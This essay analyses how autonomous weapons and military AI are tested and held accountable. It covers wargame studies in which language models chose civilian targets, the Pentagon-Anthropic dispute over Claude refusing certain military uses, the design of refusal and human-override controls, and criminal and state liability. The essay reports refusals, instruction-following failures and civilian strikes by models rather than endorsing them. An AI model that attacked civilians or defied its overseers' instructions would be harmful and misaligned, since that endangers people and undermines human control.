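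All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, almost four times Gemini 2.5's 0.90. The average casualty value was 28.4 for LLaMA and 17.6 for Gemini. Drinkall concludes that an army choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. That seems right, but a buyer would also want to know how many strikes each model ordered in total, because a model that attacks more often will usually hit more civilian objects even if its choice of targets is no worse.

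The average casualty value also rose during the simulations, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Testers who asked a model only one question about one target would have missed this increase. The models may have become more likely to accept civilian deaths as the crisis went on, much as soldiers' misconduct increased with heavy combat. But the crisis may also have changed so that the later turns called for larger attacks. To separate the two explanations, testers could present the same target early in one simulation and late in another.

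These models are no longer current, so their rates are a poor guide to today's models. Drinkall also does not claim that the rates predict the behaviour of systems adapted for military use. The sample is small too. Even if a model had ordered no civilian strikes in 30 simulations, its true rate per simulation could still be almost 10 percent. The method is still useful, because testers can apply it to every new version before an army adopts it.

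The simulations test only part of distinction. To calculate a civilian target rate, the designers must classify the targets beforehand. The test can then show whether a model chooses targets they regard as civilian, but not whether it would recognise a civilian in a blurred picture. Similarly, the Australian officers in Bell's experiment did not have to notice the illegality themselves, because the survey pointed it out. A model that passes could still fail in the field if an image classifier misdescribes a target.

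Dual-use targets are harder to score. A power station that supplies both a hospital and a radar site may be a lawful target, depending on what its destruction would achieve and how many civilians would suffer. Evaluators therefore have reason to examine a model's choices if it often selects dual-use targets, but they can't count every such choice as a violation.

### Testing proportionality without an answer key

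Many proportionality judgements have no agreed answer, and Drinkall acknowledges that strategic decisions in conflict rarely have a single right one. The casualty value leaves out the military advantage that civilian harm must be weighed against. A strike expected to kill two civilians is unlawful if it would achieve nothing of military value, while lawyers might accept one expected to kill 20 if it would destroy the headquarters directing a major offensive. A model with a lower average value has caused less simulated harm, which matters in itself, but its proportionality judgements are not necessarily better.

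Testers can still check whether a system's answers are consistent. They could describe a strike on an ammunition store that is expected to kill five civilians, then change only the number to 50. A system that rejected the first strike and approved the second would be wrong under any reading of the law. They could also change only the civilians' nationality, which should not affect the answer. Drinkall placed the crises in different regions partly to look for this kind of bias.

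A system that called every strike proportionate would pass both of these checks. Testers therefore also need cases with clear answers at both extremes, such as levelling an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry, or attacking a warship far from any civilian. Failing any of these tests is a good reason to reject a system, but passing them all doesn't show how it would judge the wide range of cases in between, where competent lawyers disagree.

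## Settle who can refuse an unlawful order or stop an attack

Officers and comrades continue to influence a soldier after basic training, and the soldier can refuse an order to commit a crime. An autonomous weapon has neither check after its legal review unless someone builds substitutes.

### What a commander can still change

Commanders are supposed to create a culture of restraint as well as aggression, and the surveys of US veterans suggest that leaders do influence how their units treat civilians. Corn thought soldiers are entitled to fight only because of this relationship with their commanders. The law reserves that privilege for people who can reason for themselves and belong to an organisation that can manage their reasoning. He thought a commander could do little more with an autonomous weapon than choose when to release it.

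That was a fair description of the weapons people imagined in 2016, but a weapon built on a language model can take instructions in words. Before a mission, a captain could tell it that a wedding party will cross the valley at noon, or that the enemy unit opposite is negotiating its surrender. This would give him some of the influence that Corn thought he would lack, but less than he has over soldiers, who also learn from things he never puts into an order. If he stops a sergeant's joke about killing prisoners, his men learn what he would probably want in situations he has not mentioned. The weapon has only his instructions, and tests show that language models under pressure do not always follow instructions.

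Plain-language instructions can also make a weapon less restrained. A captain who ordered his men to ignore white flags would risk one of them reporting him. He could type the same order into a weapon without that risk, unless the army logged such instructions or blocked them.

When developers correct a fault between missions, the update can fix every copy of the weapon at once, whereas a sergeant can't correct a whole battalion that way. But it is then the developers who shape the weapon's behavior, while the commander reports the fault and waits for a new version to pass its tests. An army could let commanders adjust a few settings themselves, such as the level of certainty required about a target, within a range that reviewers have tested. Commanders may therefore keep more influence than Corn expected, if someone plans for it before the weapon is fielded.

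### What the duty to disobey asks of a subordinate

Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a subordinate who commits a crime on orders remains responsible unless three conditions all hold: he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence matters mainly for war crimes. The duty to disobey follows from the fact that obeying would be a crime, although the article does not state that duty.

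The idea of a manifestly unlawful order is older than the treaty. In 1921 a German court in Leipzig convicted two lieutenants from a submarine that had sunk the hospital ship Llandovery Castle and then fired on the lifeboats. They had acted under their captain's orders, but the judges held that everyone knew the law forbade killing shipwrecked people. In 1956 Israeli border police at Kafr Qasim shot dead nearly 50 Arab villagers who were coming home from work, unaware that a curfew had started. An Israeli military court later wrote that a black flag flies over a manifestly unlawful order. Officers enforcing the same curfew in neighbouring villages had let latecomers go home.

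In 1973, the US Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction of Lieutenant William Calley for murdering at least 22 villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. The court's test was whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that the order was unlawful. The chief judge dissented because he thought this test was too strict for soldiers of below-average intelligence.

A subordinate therefore has to notice what an order involves, judge that it is plainly criminal, and accept the consequences of refusing. The lieutenants could see the lifeboats, but a weapon or a human gunner given only map coordinates may have no information about what makes the order criminal.

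The law requires a private to recognise only those crimes that anyone would recognise, not to decide whether a strike is proportionate. Developers could describe such flagrant cases to a weapon more easily than the whole law of targeting. A weapon that refused only manifestly unlawful attacks would meet roughly the standard that criminal law sets for soldiers who receive an order.

Soldiers who refuse an unlawful order can be threatened with death. Dražen Erdemović took part in shooting hundreds of prisoners after the fall of Srebrenica in 1995. He said that when he first refused, his superiors told him he could line up with the victims. In 1997 a majority of the appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people but can reduce his sentence, which in Erdemović's case was five years in prison.

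A machine has no life or career to lose, so it could refuse repeatedly as easily as once. But its refusal is also less persuasive, because commanders may assume that the weapon is faulty and ask an engineer to fix it. A soldier risks a court-martial by refusing, which gives his superiors reason to ask what is wrong with the order.

### Restraint beyond what the law demands

Soldiers also hold their fire when nobody could blame them for shooting. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because he was a poor shot and partly because he didn't feel like shooting a man who seemed so much like himself. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several such stories, and *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) uses them to argue against autonomous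 weapons. The paper accepts for the sake of argument that such weapons could obey the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do, but argues that they could still clash with the humanitarian ethos behind the law.

One reason to settle who can stop an attack is that the law permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires or encourages them. It tolerates violence as a compromise, and anyone in the chain of command may decide not to attack. Shany and Shereshevsky picture an autonomous weapon that would attack every legitimate target, all the time, with as much force as the law allows. The result could come close to total war even if every attack were lawful.

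Their other reason is moral. Some critics argue that a machine degrades its victims because it cannot value their lives, or that only human deliberation can justify killing. Shany and Shereshevsky, like Heller, see a problem with both arguments, because people have already decided what the weapon may attack. They have more sympathy with arguments from compassion, but their own argument is about choice. A soldier can decide not to pull the trigger for any reason, even on a whim. They argue that this freedom preserves some of his humanity and leaves the person in his sights some hope, whereas with a machine the outcome is fixed in advance. They link this to dignity using the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that people should partly author their own lives.

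Shany and Shereshevsky conclude that a human operator must be able to intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement, and that choosing to deploy the weapon is not enough. They don't claim that existing law clearly requires this. A broad reading of the general principle of humanity might support it, but military lawyers could then read the principle of military necessity just as broadly. The two find human rights law more promising because the UN Human Rights Committee reads the right to life as including a life with dignity. Shany sat on that committee when it said that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons without establishing that their use respects the right to life. Still, both would prefer new rules written for these weapons.

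They also accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument, and they think states should make that case in the weapons review. A machine that imitated human restraint would also weaken the argument, though it would still be following a script when it showed mercy.

Heller replies, in an argument Shany and Shereshevsky discuss, that anyone who counts soldiers' compassion must also count the soldiers who lack it and deliberately kill civilians. A machine has no friend to avenge after an ambush, but Shany and Shereshevsky point out that one built to imitate people might also copy their fear, hatred and desire for revenge. They answer objections like Heller's by saying that their case depends on choice, not on good emotions. That is consistent, but an army that leaves soldiers free to show mercy also leaves them able to be cruel.

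Replacing soldiers with a machine could save civilians but kill more people overall. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that soldiers encounter 1,000 enemy fighters whom they may lawfully shoot and 1,000 civilians. They spare 50 fighters out of pity and kill 20 civilians out of anger. A machine in their place kills all the fighters and, by mistake, five civilians. The soldiers kill 970 people and the machine kills 1,005, but the machine kills 15 fewer civilians. Someone who values every life equally will prefer the soldiers, unless the spared fighters go on to kill others, while someone who cares most about protecting civilians will prefer the machine. No study cited in the essay measures how often soldiers spare lawful targets, so the actual trade-off is unknown.

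The claim about full force is also weaker than the claim about choice. A commander can order an autonomous weapon to attack only armoured vehicles, which is much narrower than the law requires. The man holding up his trousers would then survive without anyone having taken pity on him. Many victims of war already have no hope of being spared at the last moment. A gunner firing at a trench 20 kilometres away, for example, never sees the people in it. The argument from the target's hope is therefore strongest where a human attacker would have seen the target, as infantry and drone pilots often do.

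### Surrender under three designs

Suppose a drone is attacking six soldiers in a trench. One waves a white shirt, two sit with their hands raised, one lies still, and two are out of sight. Article 41 protects those who clearly express an intention to surrender and do not try to escape, but the soldier waving the shirt may not be surrendering for all six. Corn would want the weapon to recognise who is already out of the fight and when to offer an enemy the chance to surrender. Making that offer would require a way to communicate and, in practice, somebody to take the prisoners.

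A soldier may also be hors de combat without surrendering, because the article protects anyone "in the power of an adverse Party". Umbrello and Wood argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that whether someone is in an enemy's power depends on what each side can do to the other. They imagine a tank brigade in the desert meeting Iraqi infantry who have only rifles and cannot call for help. The Iraqis cannot harm the tanks, so they are arguably hors de combat. If the tanks have their own infantry walking beside them, the Iraqis remain lawful targets because they can kill those soldiers.

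On this reading, the less vulnerable a weapon is, the more often it must spare people who have made no gesture of surrender. Umbrello and Wood admit that reasonable people will disagree about such cases. Corn, by contrast, argues that limiting lethal force only because the attacker is a machine would give the enemy an "unjustified windfall." His view fits military practice better, since armies routinely attack enemies who cannot hit back.

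A weapon that always obeys will attack the trench if ordered to, whatever the men in it do. This gives the commander power over his own side as well as the enemy, because he no longer needs subordinates who are willing to carry out the order. The curfew led to a massacre at Kafr Qasim but not in the neighbouring villages because officers in those villages acted differently, whereas obedient weapons would have acted the same way everywhere. The design also fails when an honest commander doesn't know about the white shirt. But the weapon also obeys an order to stop, so a commander who learns of the surrender can call off the attack as long as the radio link works.

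A weapon that refuses to fire on listed grounds could hold its fire whenever it detects raised hands or a white flag, even if it has no radio link or its commander wants the surrendering men killed. This gives the people who write the list power over the commander, and they will leave out some cases, such as a man who can raise only one arm. An enemy who learns the list could fake surrender by waving a shirt while his comrades move a mortar into position. Article 37 of the Protocol bans feigning surrender in order to kill, injure or capture an adversary, but a few successful tricks would put developers under pressure to remove surrender from the list. Letting the commander override a refusal would give him back most of his power, but without an override, a false alarm may get his own soldiers killed.

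A weapon that stops and asks a person restores the last-minute choice that Shany and Shereshevsky value, but the operator's workload affects how much choice he really has. If he supervises 40 drones and each asks six questions an hour, he has 15 seconds for each answer and may start approving attacks out of habit. Shany and Shereshevsky think a formal ability to say no is enough for their argument, since the law also holds soldiers responsible for what they do under heavy pressure. That seems too generous, because an operator who approves everything gives the men in the trench little more hope than a machine would.

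Operators may not behave this way. Shany and Shereshevsky cite an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn in which members of the public identified objects with advice from people or AI. They trusted people more than AI when the adviser was highly trained, but trusted AI more when the adviser was less trained. Familiarity with AI made them rely on it more, and drone operators would soon become familiar with theirs.

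Some of the operator's power also passes to whoever decides when the weapon prompts the operator and how the prompt is worded. An operator is likely to respond differently to "six armed men, one moving" than to "one man waving a white shirt". If the weapon doesn't detect the shirt, it won't prompt the operator about it. Someone must also decide what the weapon does when the enemy jams its link to the operator. If it holds its fire, the enemy can disarm it by jamming, but if it attacks, the men in the trench may die because their own side's jamming blocked the prompt.

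For surrender, it seems best to let either the weapon or a person stop an attack. The weapon would hold its fire on its own when it sees a clear signal of surrender, ask a person about doubtful cases, and always obey an order to stop. It would need a person's permission to resume the attack, and it would wait if it got no answer. An army will find this hard to accept where its own troops are under fire, but when only the drone is at risk, the result is that some drones are lost and some enemies escape.

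### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic over who may set such limits. The department had used a government version of Claude since March 2025. The contract terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

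According to the court order, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department in emails that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He said the limits were based on knowledge of the model's failures and were "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. The company also appealed to its values, saying that dropping the limits would erode its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

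On 9 January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

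Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He wrote that he would never let such a company "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars".

Two courts have since ruled on the government's measures, under different statutes. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation two to one, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation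 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

The courts disagreed about whether Anthropic could enforce its limits through the model itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the military usage policy purely contractual, because Anthropic could neither enforce it technologically nor see directly how the department used Claude. The Washington majority pointed to restrictions inside the model that had stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic could enforce its contract through training, a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The government's briefs in California had repeatedly cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control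 and Prevention, but that agency used the commercial version of Claude.

This difference matters for weapons generally because a contract term binds the customer without changing which orders the model follows. A trained refusal takes effect in the middle of an operation, possibly when nobody expects it. The majority reasonably worries about such surprises, because a commander cannot plan around a weapon without knowing when it will refuse. A list of grounds for refusal that the commander has read and testers have checked would remove much of the surprise.

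Anthropic wanted to exclude uses that the law may permit, so the dispute was not about unlawful orders. In that respect its position resembles Orwell's more than that of a sailor ordered to fire on lifeboats. But a supplier's condition applies to every mission, while Orwell spared one man. In April, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche objected that operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. The objection is serious because voters can remove a president but have no such power over a company's chief executive.

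A clause that allows all lawful uses has its own weakness, because in practice the department's lawyers will usually make the final decision on what is lawful. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat.

Congress could settle the grounds for refusal by statute, which would answer Blanche's objection without leaving the matter to the department. Without such a law, a supplier's limits will last only while the department wants the product more than it dislikes them. Even the California court said the department is free to choose another supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic he had many to choose from.

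## Place the threat of punishment on people and states

The threat of a trial may deter the people who build, approve, launch and command an autonomous weapon, but it cannot deter the weapon itself. The threat only works on someone whom a court could convict and who could have made the weapon behave differently. For most of these people, at least one of those conditions is doubtful.

### The operator

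Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" for the crimes that the International Criminal Court tries, unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's appeal judges interpreted those words to mean virtual certainty in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader.

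An operator who sets a weapon to attack anything that moves and sends it over a crowded market meets this test, even though software picks the individual victims. Suppose instead that he knows the weapon mistakes civilians for fighters in 5 percent of its attacks, and launches it hoping that this attack will go well. Many national laws would call this recklessness if he had no good reason to take the risk. It does not meet Article 30, because one in twenty is far from certainty. The grave breaches in Additional Protocol I may also cover recklessness. The Yugoslavia tribunal held, in the trial of Stanislav Galić, a general who had commanded the siege of Sarajevo, that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly.

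Repeated use makes Article 30 harder to apply. If the operator launches 90 such attacks, the chance that none of them hits civilians by mistake is about 1 percent (0.95⁹⁰). He can be almost sure of killing some civilians without being sure about any single attack. A prosecutor might call that virtual certainty. The defence would answer that the crime is directing an attack at civilians, and that he directed none of the 90 at them. The defence probably has the better argument, since any general in a long war knows that some of his bombs will hit civilians.

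An honest mistake can prevent a prosecution even when no autonomous weapon is involved. In September 2009 the German colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike near Kunduz on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. The strike killed roughly a hundred people, many of them villagers who had come to collect fuel. German federal prosecutors closed their investigation the next year because Klein, relying on an informant, had believed that only insurgents were there. An operator whose screen labelled a target as military could make the same defence, unless someone had warned him not to trust the label.

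Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, expects that intent may become impossible to prove once autonomous weapons act too fast for people to supervise. He does not want courts to stretch criminal law in response, because fairness to the accused limits how far it may go. The weapon's recordings might help a prosecutor show what the operator saw and which warnings the operator dismissed, but the operator's army would have to keep the recordings and hand them over.

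### The commander

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his effective command and control if he knew or should have known about them and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This responsibility depends on a subordinate having committed a crime. A weapon cannot commit one because it has no intent, so when it kills prisoners, its commander may have no crime to answer for. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic raised this objection in *Mind the Gap* (2015) and added that a commander cannot punish a robot afterwards, although punishing offenders is part of his duty.

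Article 28 is also one of the few rules in international criminal law that can convict someone for what he should have known. If a commander's men shoot prisoners after he has ignored the warning signs, he can go to prison. If his weapons do it after he has ignored the same signs, prosecutors have to prove that he intended the killings or was virtually certain of them. Replacing soldiers with machines therefore moves him to a more lenient standard. States could close this gap by creating an offence of failing to control a weapon, but the current statute has none. (Article 28 still applies when a human operator under his command uses the weapon to commit a crime.)

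Ohlin (2016) argues in *The Combatant's Stance* that criminal law already has a way to hold commanders responsible when they kill through machines. Courts developed it for people who killed through organisations. In 1944, German soldiers marched the captured crew of a US bomber through the streets of the island of Borkum. Soldiers and civilians beat the airmen, who were then shot. Prosecutors could not attribute each harm to one person, so they described the accused as equally important cogs in a wheel. When Israel tried Adolf Eichmann, the judges found that he had driven the machine of the Holocaust and was more than a cog in it.

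The German lawyer Claus Roxin turned this image into a doctrine. It holds that the principal offender is whoever controls the crime, even if others carry it out, and that this control can be exercised through an organised apparatus. Under an older rule, courts could treat a person as someone else's instrument only if he was innocent, like a child whom an adult sends to steal. International criminal law dropped that rule, so a leader can be the perpetrator even when the people he used are guilty too.

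Ohlin concludes that courts can convict a machine's commander without deciding whether the machine is a moral agent. He expects enemy soldiers to treat a sophisticated weapon as if it had beliefs and aims, because they could not otherwise predict what it will do. This "combatant's stance", as he calls it, does not affect the commander's guilt.

This answers the worry that a commander could escape blame by pointing to his weapon's decisions. But Roxin's doctrine depends on control, and a commander who cannot predict which targets his weapon will choose has less control than Eichmann had over his trains. Ohlin also accepts that international criminal law deals poorly with recklessness, which he expects in many of these cases. Because the law has no equivalent of manslaughter, a court would have to either mislabel a reckless commander's offence by convicting him of the same crime as one who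 planned a massacre, or acquit him and leave the deaths unpunished.

National law is less limited. US military law punishes involuntary manslaughter through culpable negligence, and negligent dereliction of duty even when nobody dies. Such charges fit a commander who ignored a weapon's known faults, but his own army decides whether to bring them.

### Developers and approving officials

Developers make the choices that determine most of a learned weapon's behaviour, so deterring them could be especially useful, but they are also the hardest to convict. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, someone who supplies the means for a crime is guilty of assisting it only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it. An engineer who secretly trains a weapon to attack one ethnic group might meet this test, but one who carelessly leaves ambulances out of the training images does not. Responsibility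 is also divided when hundreds of people collect data, write simulators and set scores, and none of them knows everything that went wrong.

Lawsuits by victims could make carelessness expensive even without proof of intent, but US law blocks many of them. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a warship with the computerised Aegis air-defence system, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and companies that had worked on Aegis, but a US appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the claims arose from combat.

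The Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* protects military contractors more generally. A contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. The last condition discourages companies from hiding a known fault, but a company that never tested its system on ambulances knows of no such fault to disclose. Criminal liability that depends on knowledge creates the same problem, because a developer who finds out less is less likely to be convicted. Making it an offence to skip certain tests would remove this advantage.

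The official who approves the weapon is easier to identify, since he signed a file that lists the evidence he had. But a breach of Article 36, the duty to review new weapons, is a wrong by the state, not a crime by the official. He might be charged under domestic law for hiding a failed test, but probably not for a reasonable judgement that turned out badly. Harsher liability would make him more careful, but it might also lead him to reject useful weapons, because nobody would prosecute him for a delay. The recent US counter-drone memo discourages officials from rejecting requests by requiring a signed explanation when they do.

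### Sparrow's argument that nobody may be responsible

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argued that the problem is more fundamental than gaps in statutes. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be a burden.

Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be blamed for an autonomous weapon's attack. The programmers may have warned the buyers about the risk, and the more autonomous the machine is, the less they determine its choices. He argued that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander ordered the machine into battle, but he did not order the attack and could not control it. The machine chose the attack, but it cannot be punished because it cannot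 suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can justly answer for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

Sparrow's argument depends on a machine autonomous enough to relieve the people around it of blame, but not autonomous enough to be blamed itself. No known weapon that selects targets with a trained classifier is like this. Such a weapon has no reasons for sparing or killing prisoners, and its mistakes are more like those of an unreliable missile than those of a grown child. Anyone who launches an unreliable missile is responsible for taking that risk. Language-model agents that find their own way around an obstacle come closer to Sparrow's machine, but they too act within limits and permissions set by people.

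The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested another solution, that a senior person accept responsibility in advance as a condition of holding the post. Someone would then answer for each death, and a minister who had signed such an agreement would probably read the test results closely. But consent probably doesn't make the punishment just. Imprisoning a minister for an error that no amount of care would have prevented punishes him for bad luck, though making him resign over it is a familiar political practice.

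Sparrow's premise that someone must be answerable for every death also seems too strict for war as it is fought now. After the attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime. Many people found that outcome inadequate, but few concluded that all air strikes were immoral. Sparrow's objection would be stronger against a weapon that produced such cases every week than against one that produced them as rarely as soldiers do.

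### The state

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under the *Articles on State Responsibility*, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The Articles do not add a general requirement of fault. A responsible state must stop the breach, offer assurances against repetition where circumstances require them, and make full reparation. Saxon recommends using these rules alongside prosecutions, which only address past conduct.

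However, a state is responsible only if it has breached an obligation. If its army took every feasible precaution and the weapon killed civilians through an error that nobody could reasonably have expected, there may have been no breach, in which case the state owes nothing.

The lawyer Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" to make states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even where no person acted with criminal intent. States could go further and accept liability for accidental harm, as they have for spacecraft. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a satellite is liable for any damage the satellite causes on the ground, whether or not the state was at fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars.

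Liability without fault is particularly attractive for learned weapons because victims would not have to find the error among millions of parameters, and the state would gain nothing by remaining ignorant. The state could also pass the cost to the supplier by contract, which might hold developers accountable when no criminal court could. But a state at war would face claims from its enemy's citizens every week, whereas falling satellites seldom hit anyone. *Mind the Gap* expresses doubt that governments would agree to such a scheme, and argues that money alone does not express moral blame.

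Even existing claims against states are hard to enforce. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity from claims in Italian courts over Nazi war crimes, and the court can hear cases only against states that have accepted its jurisdiction. It can still award large sums. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo 325 million dollars. States also sometimes pay without admitting liability. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655. It is uncertain how much such payments deter, because they often come years after the decision-makers have left office.

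### A weapon that passed review

Suppose a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives onto it, is searching for mobile rocket launchers. It has completed 30,000 trials without an error, and reviewers have approved it for use in rural areas. A captain orders an operator to launch it over a valley road where scouts have seen launchers and no civilian traffic. An hour later, a dam fails upstream. Families flee on tractors pulling trailers of long irrigation pipes, a load nobody had included in the simulator. The weapon attacks one of the trailers and kills seven people.

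The captain reports the error. Two days later, with the road still full of refugees, he orders another launch, and the weapon hits a second trailer.

| | First strike | Second strike |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Honest mistake, no intent | Possibly reckless if he knew about the first strike |
| Captain | No crime if he checked what he could | Probably breached the duty of precaution; possibly manslaughter under national law |
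| Developer | No crime for an unforeseen gap in the simulator | Possible liability at home if he received the report and withheld a warning |
| Approving official | No crime if the evidence supported approval | Possible discipline if he had been told and left the approval unchanged |
| State | Probably no duty to pay if precautions were adequate | Responsible for the captain's breach |

Whether the captain is to blame for the first strike depends on how long the weapon had been circling. The March 2026 version of the ICRC's position paper requires commanders to assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, including reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and attack. If the dam failed within 20 minutes of activation, the strike may be nobody's fault. But if the captain left the weapon over the valley for 12 hours, he should have expected that civilian traffic might appear,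 even if he could not have predicted pipes on trailers.

A threat of punishment could have saved lives at the second strike. The captain could have kept the weapon on the ground, and the developer could have warned every other unit that used it. But the International Criminal Court would probably acquit the captain if he sincerely hoped to hit a launcher.

### Retraining the weapon and punishing a soldier

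After the first strike, developers could retrain the weapon on thousands of simulated trailers, so that every copy makes that mistake less often. Imprisoning a soldier, by contrast, does not help his replacement see any better.

Retraining corrects a narrower fault than punishment does, however. A soldier convicted of shooting at refugees on a trailer will understand that he must not shoot at refugees on a bus either, and so will others who hear of the case. A retrained system may learn only that pipes on trailers are harmless, and an enemy could then hide a rocket launcher among pipes. Another manufacturer's weapon will also make the same mistake unless its developers learn what happened, and companies and armies have reasons to keep that secret.

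Punishment can warn people far from the crime, but if the captain goes to prison because he reported the first strike, other captains will report less. Developers will then lose the information they need for retraining. In civil aviation, international rules require accident investigations to be separate from any proceedings about blame, and the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. An army could likewise protect people who promptly report a weapon's errors and punish those who conceal a report or launch the weapon again without acting on it.

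Armies already combine correction with punishment. The measures after the Kunduz hospital attack included removal from command, letters of reprimand and retraining. Combining them made sense because the people who had made the errors could also learn from them. With a trained weapon, the developers do the retraining, but a captain or an operator is most likely to face discipline, so the threat of punishment may not reach the people who could have prevented the error.

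Retraining also does nothing for the relatives of the seven dead, whereas a trial can establish in public that someone wronged them. An open inquiry and compensation could do part of this even where nobody committed a crime.

### What states agreed in Geneva in 2026

The expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted its elements of an instrument by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented them a week later in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the elements require control and human judgment "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict" and include measures on responsibility and accountability.

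Earlier versions had "human judgment and control", and the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the argument over changing this to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the old phrase might suggest that people must control a weapon continuously. The United Kingdom argued that human action is only one of the controls an army needs. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" to apply to both "control" and "judgment". Panama connected the dispute to punishment, arguing that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible when a weapon's operation leads to a war crime.

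The ICRC told the same meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. It said that in air defence, threats can arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully.

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) noted with approval that a draft from March said responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". This would rule out the defence that the weapon made the decision, but it leaves open which person should be held responsible and what state of mind that would require. On 3 September, Armenia still welcomed the draft's references to human responsibility, accountability and a responsible human chain of command, according to the United Nations' transcript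 of that day's debate, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

By then the chair had removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, covered manufacturing and other matters. He explained that some states rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. He had also cut another paragraph, near the end, to its essentials, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". That paragraph probably concerned accountability, the last topic in the elements. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down".

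Turkey agreed to join the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. Turkey added that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. On Turkey's reading, the elements would not help investigators from another country trace an unlawful attack to a developer's choices.

The definition may make evasion somewhat harder. The chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. A weapon that picks its own targets within a category counts as autonomous, but one that chooses among a specific group of targets the attackers identified themselves may not.

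The review conference's mandate of 21 November leaves the instrument's legal force open until 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that states used the word "develop" because some delegations refused "negotiate". Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules, and that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. Austria had argued in September that different national interpretations would undermine the law, and that another round of discussion would settle nothing.

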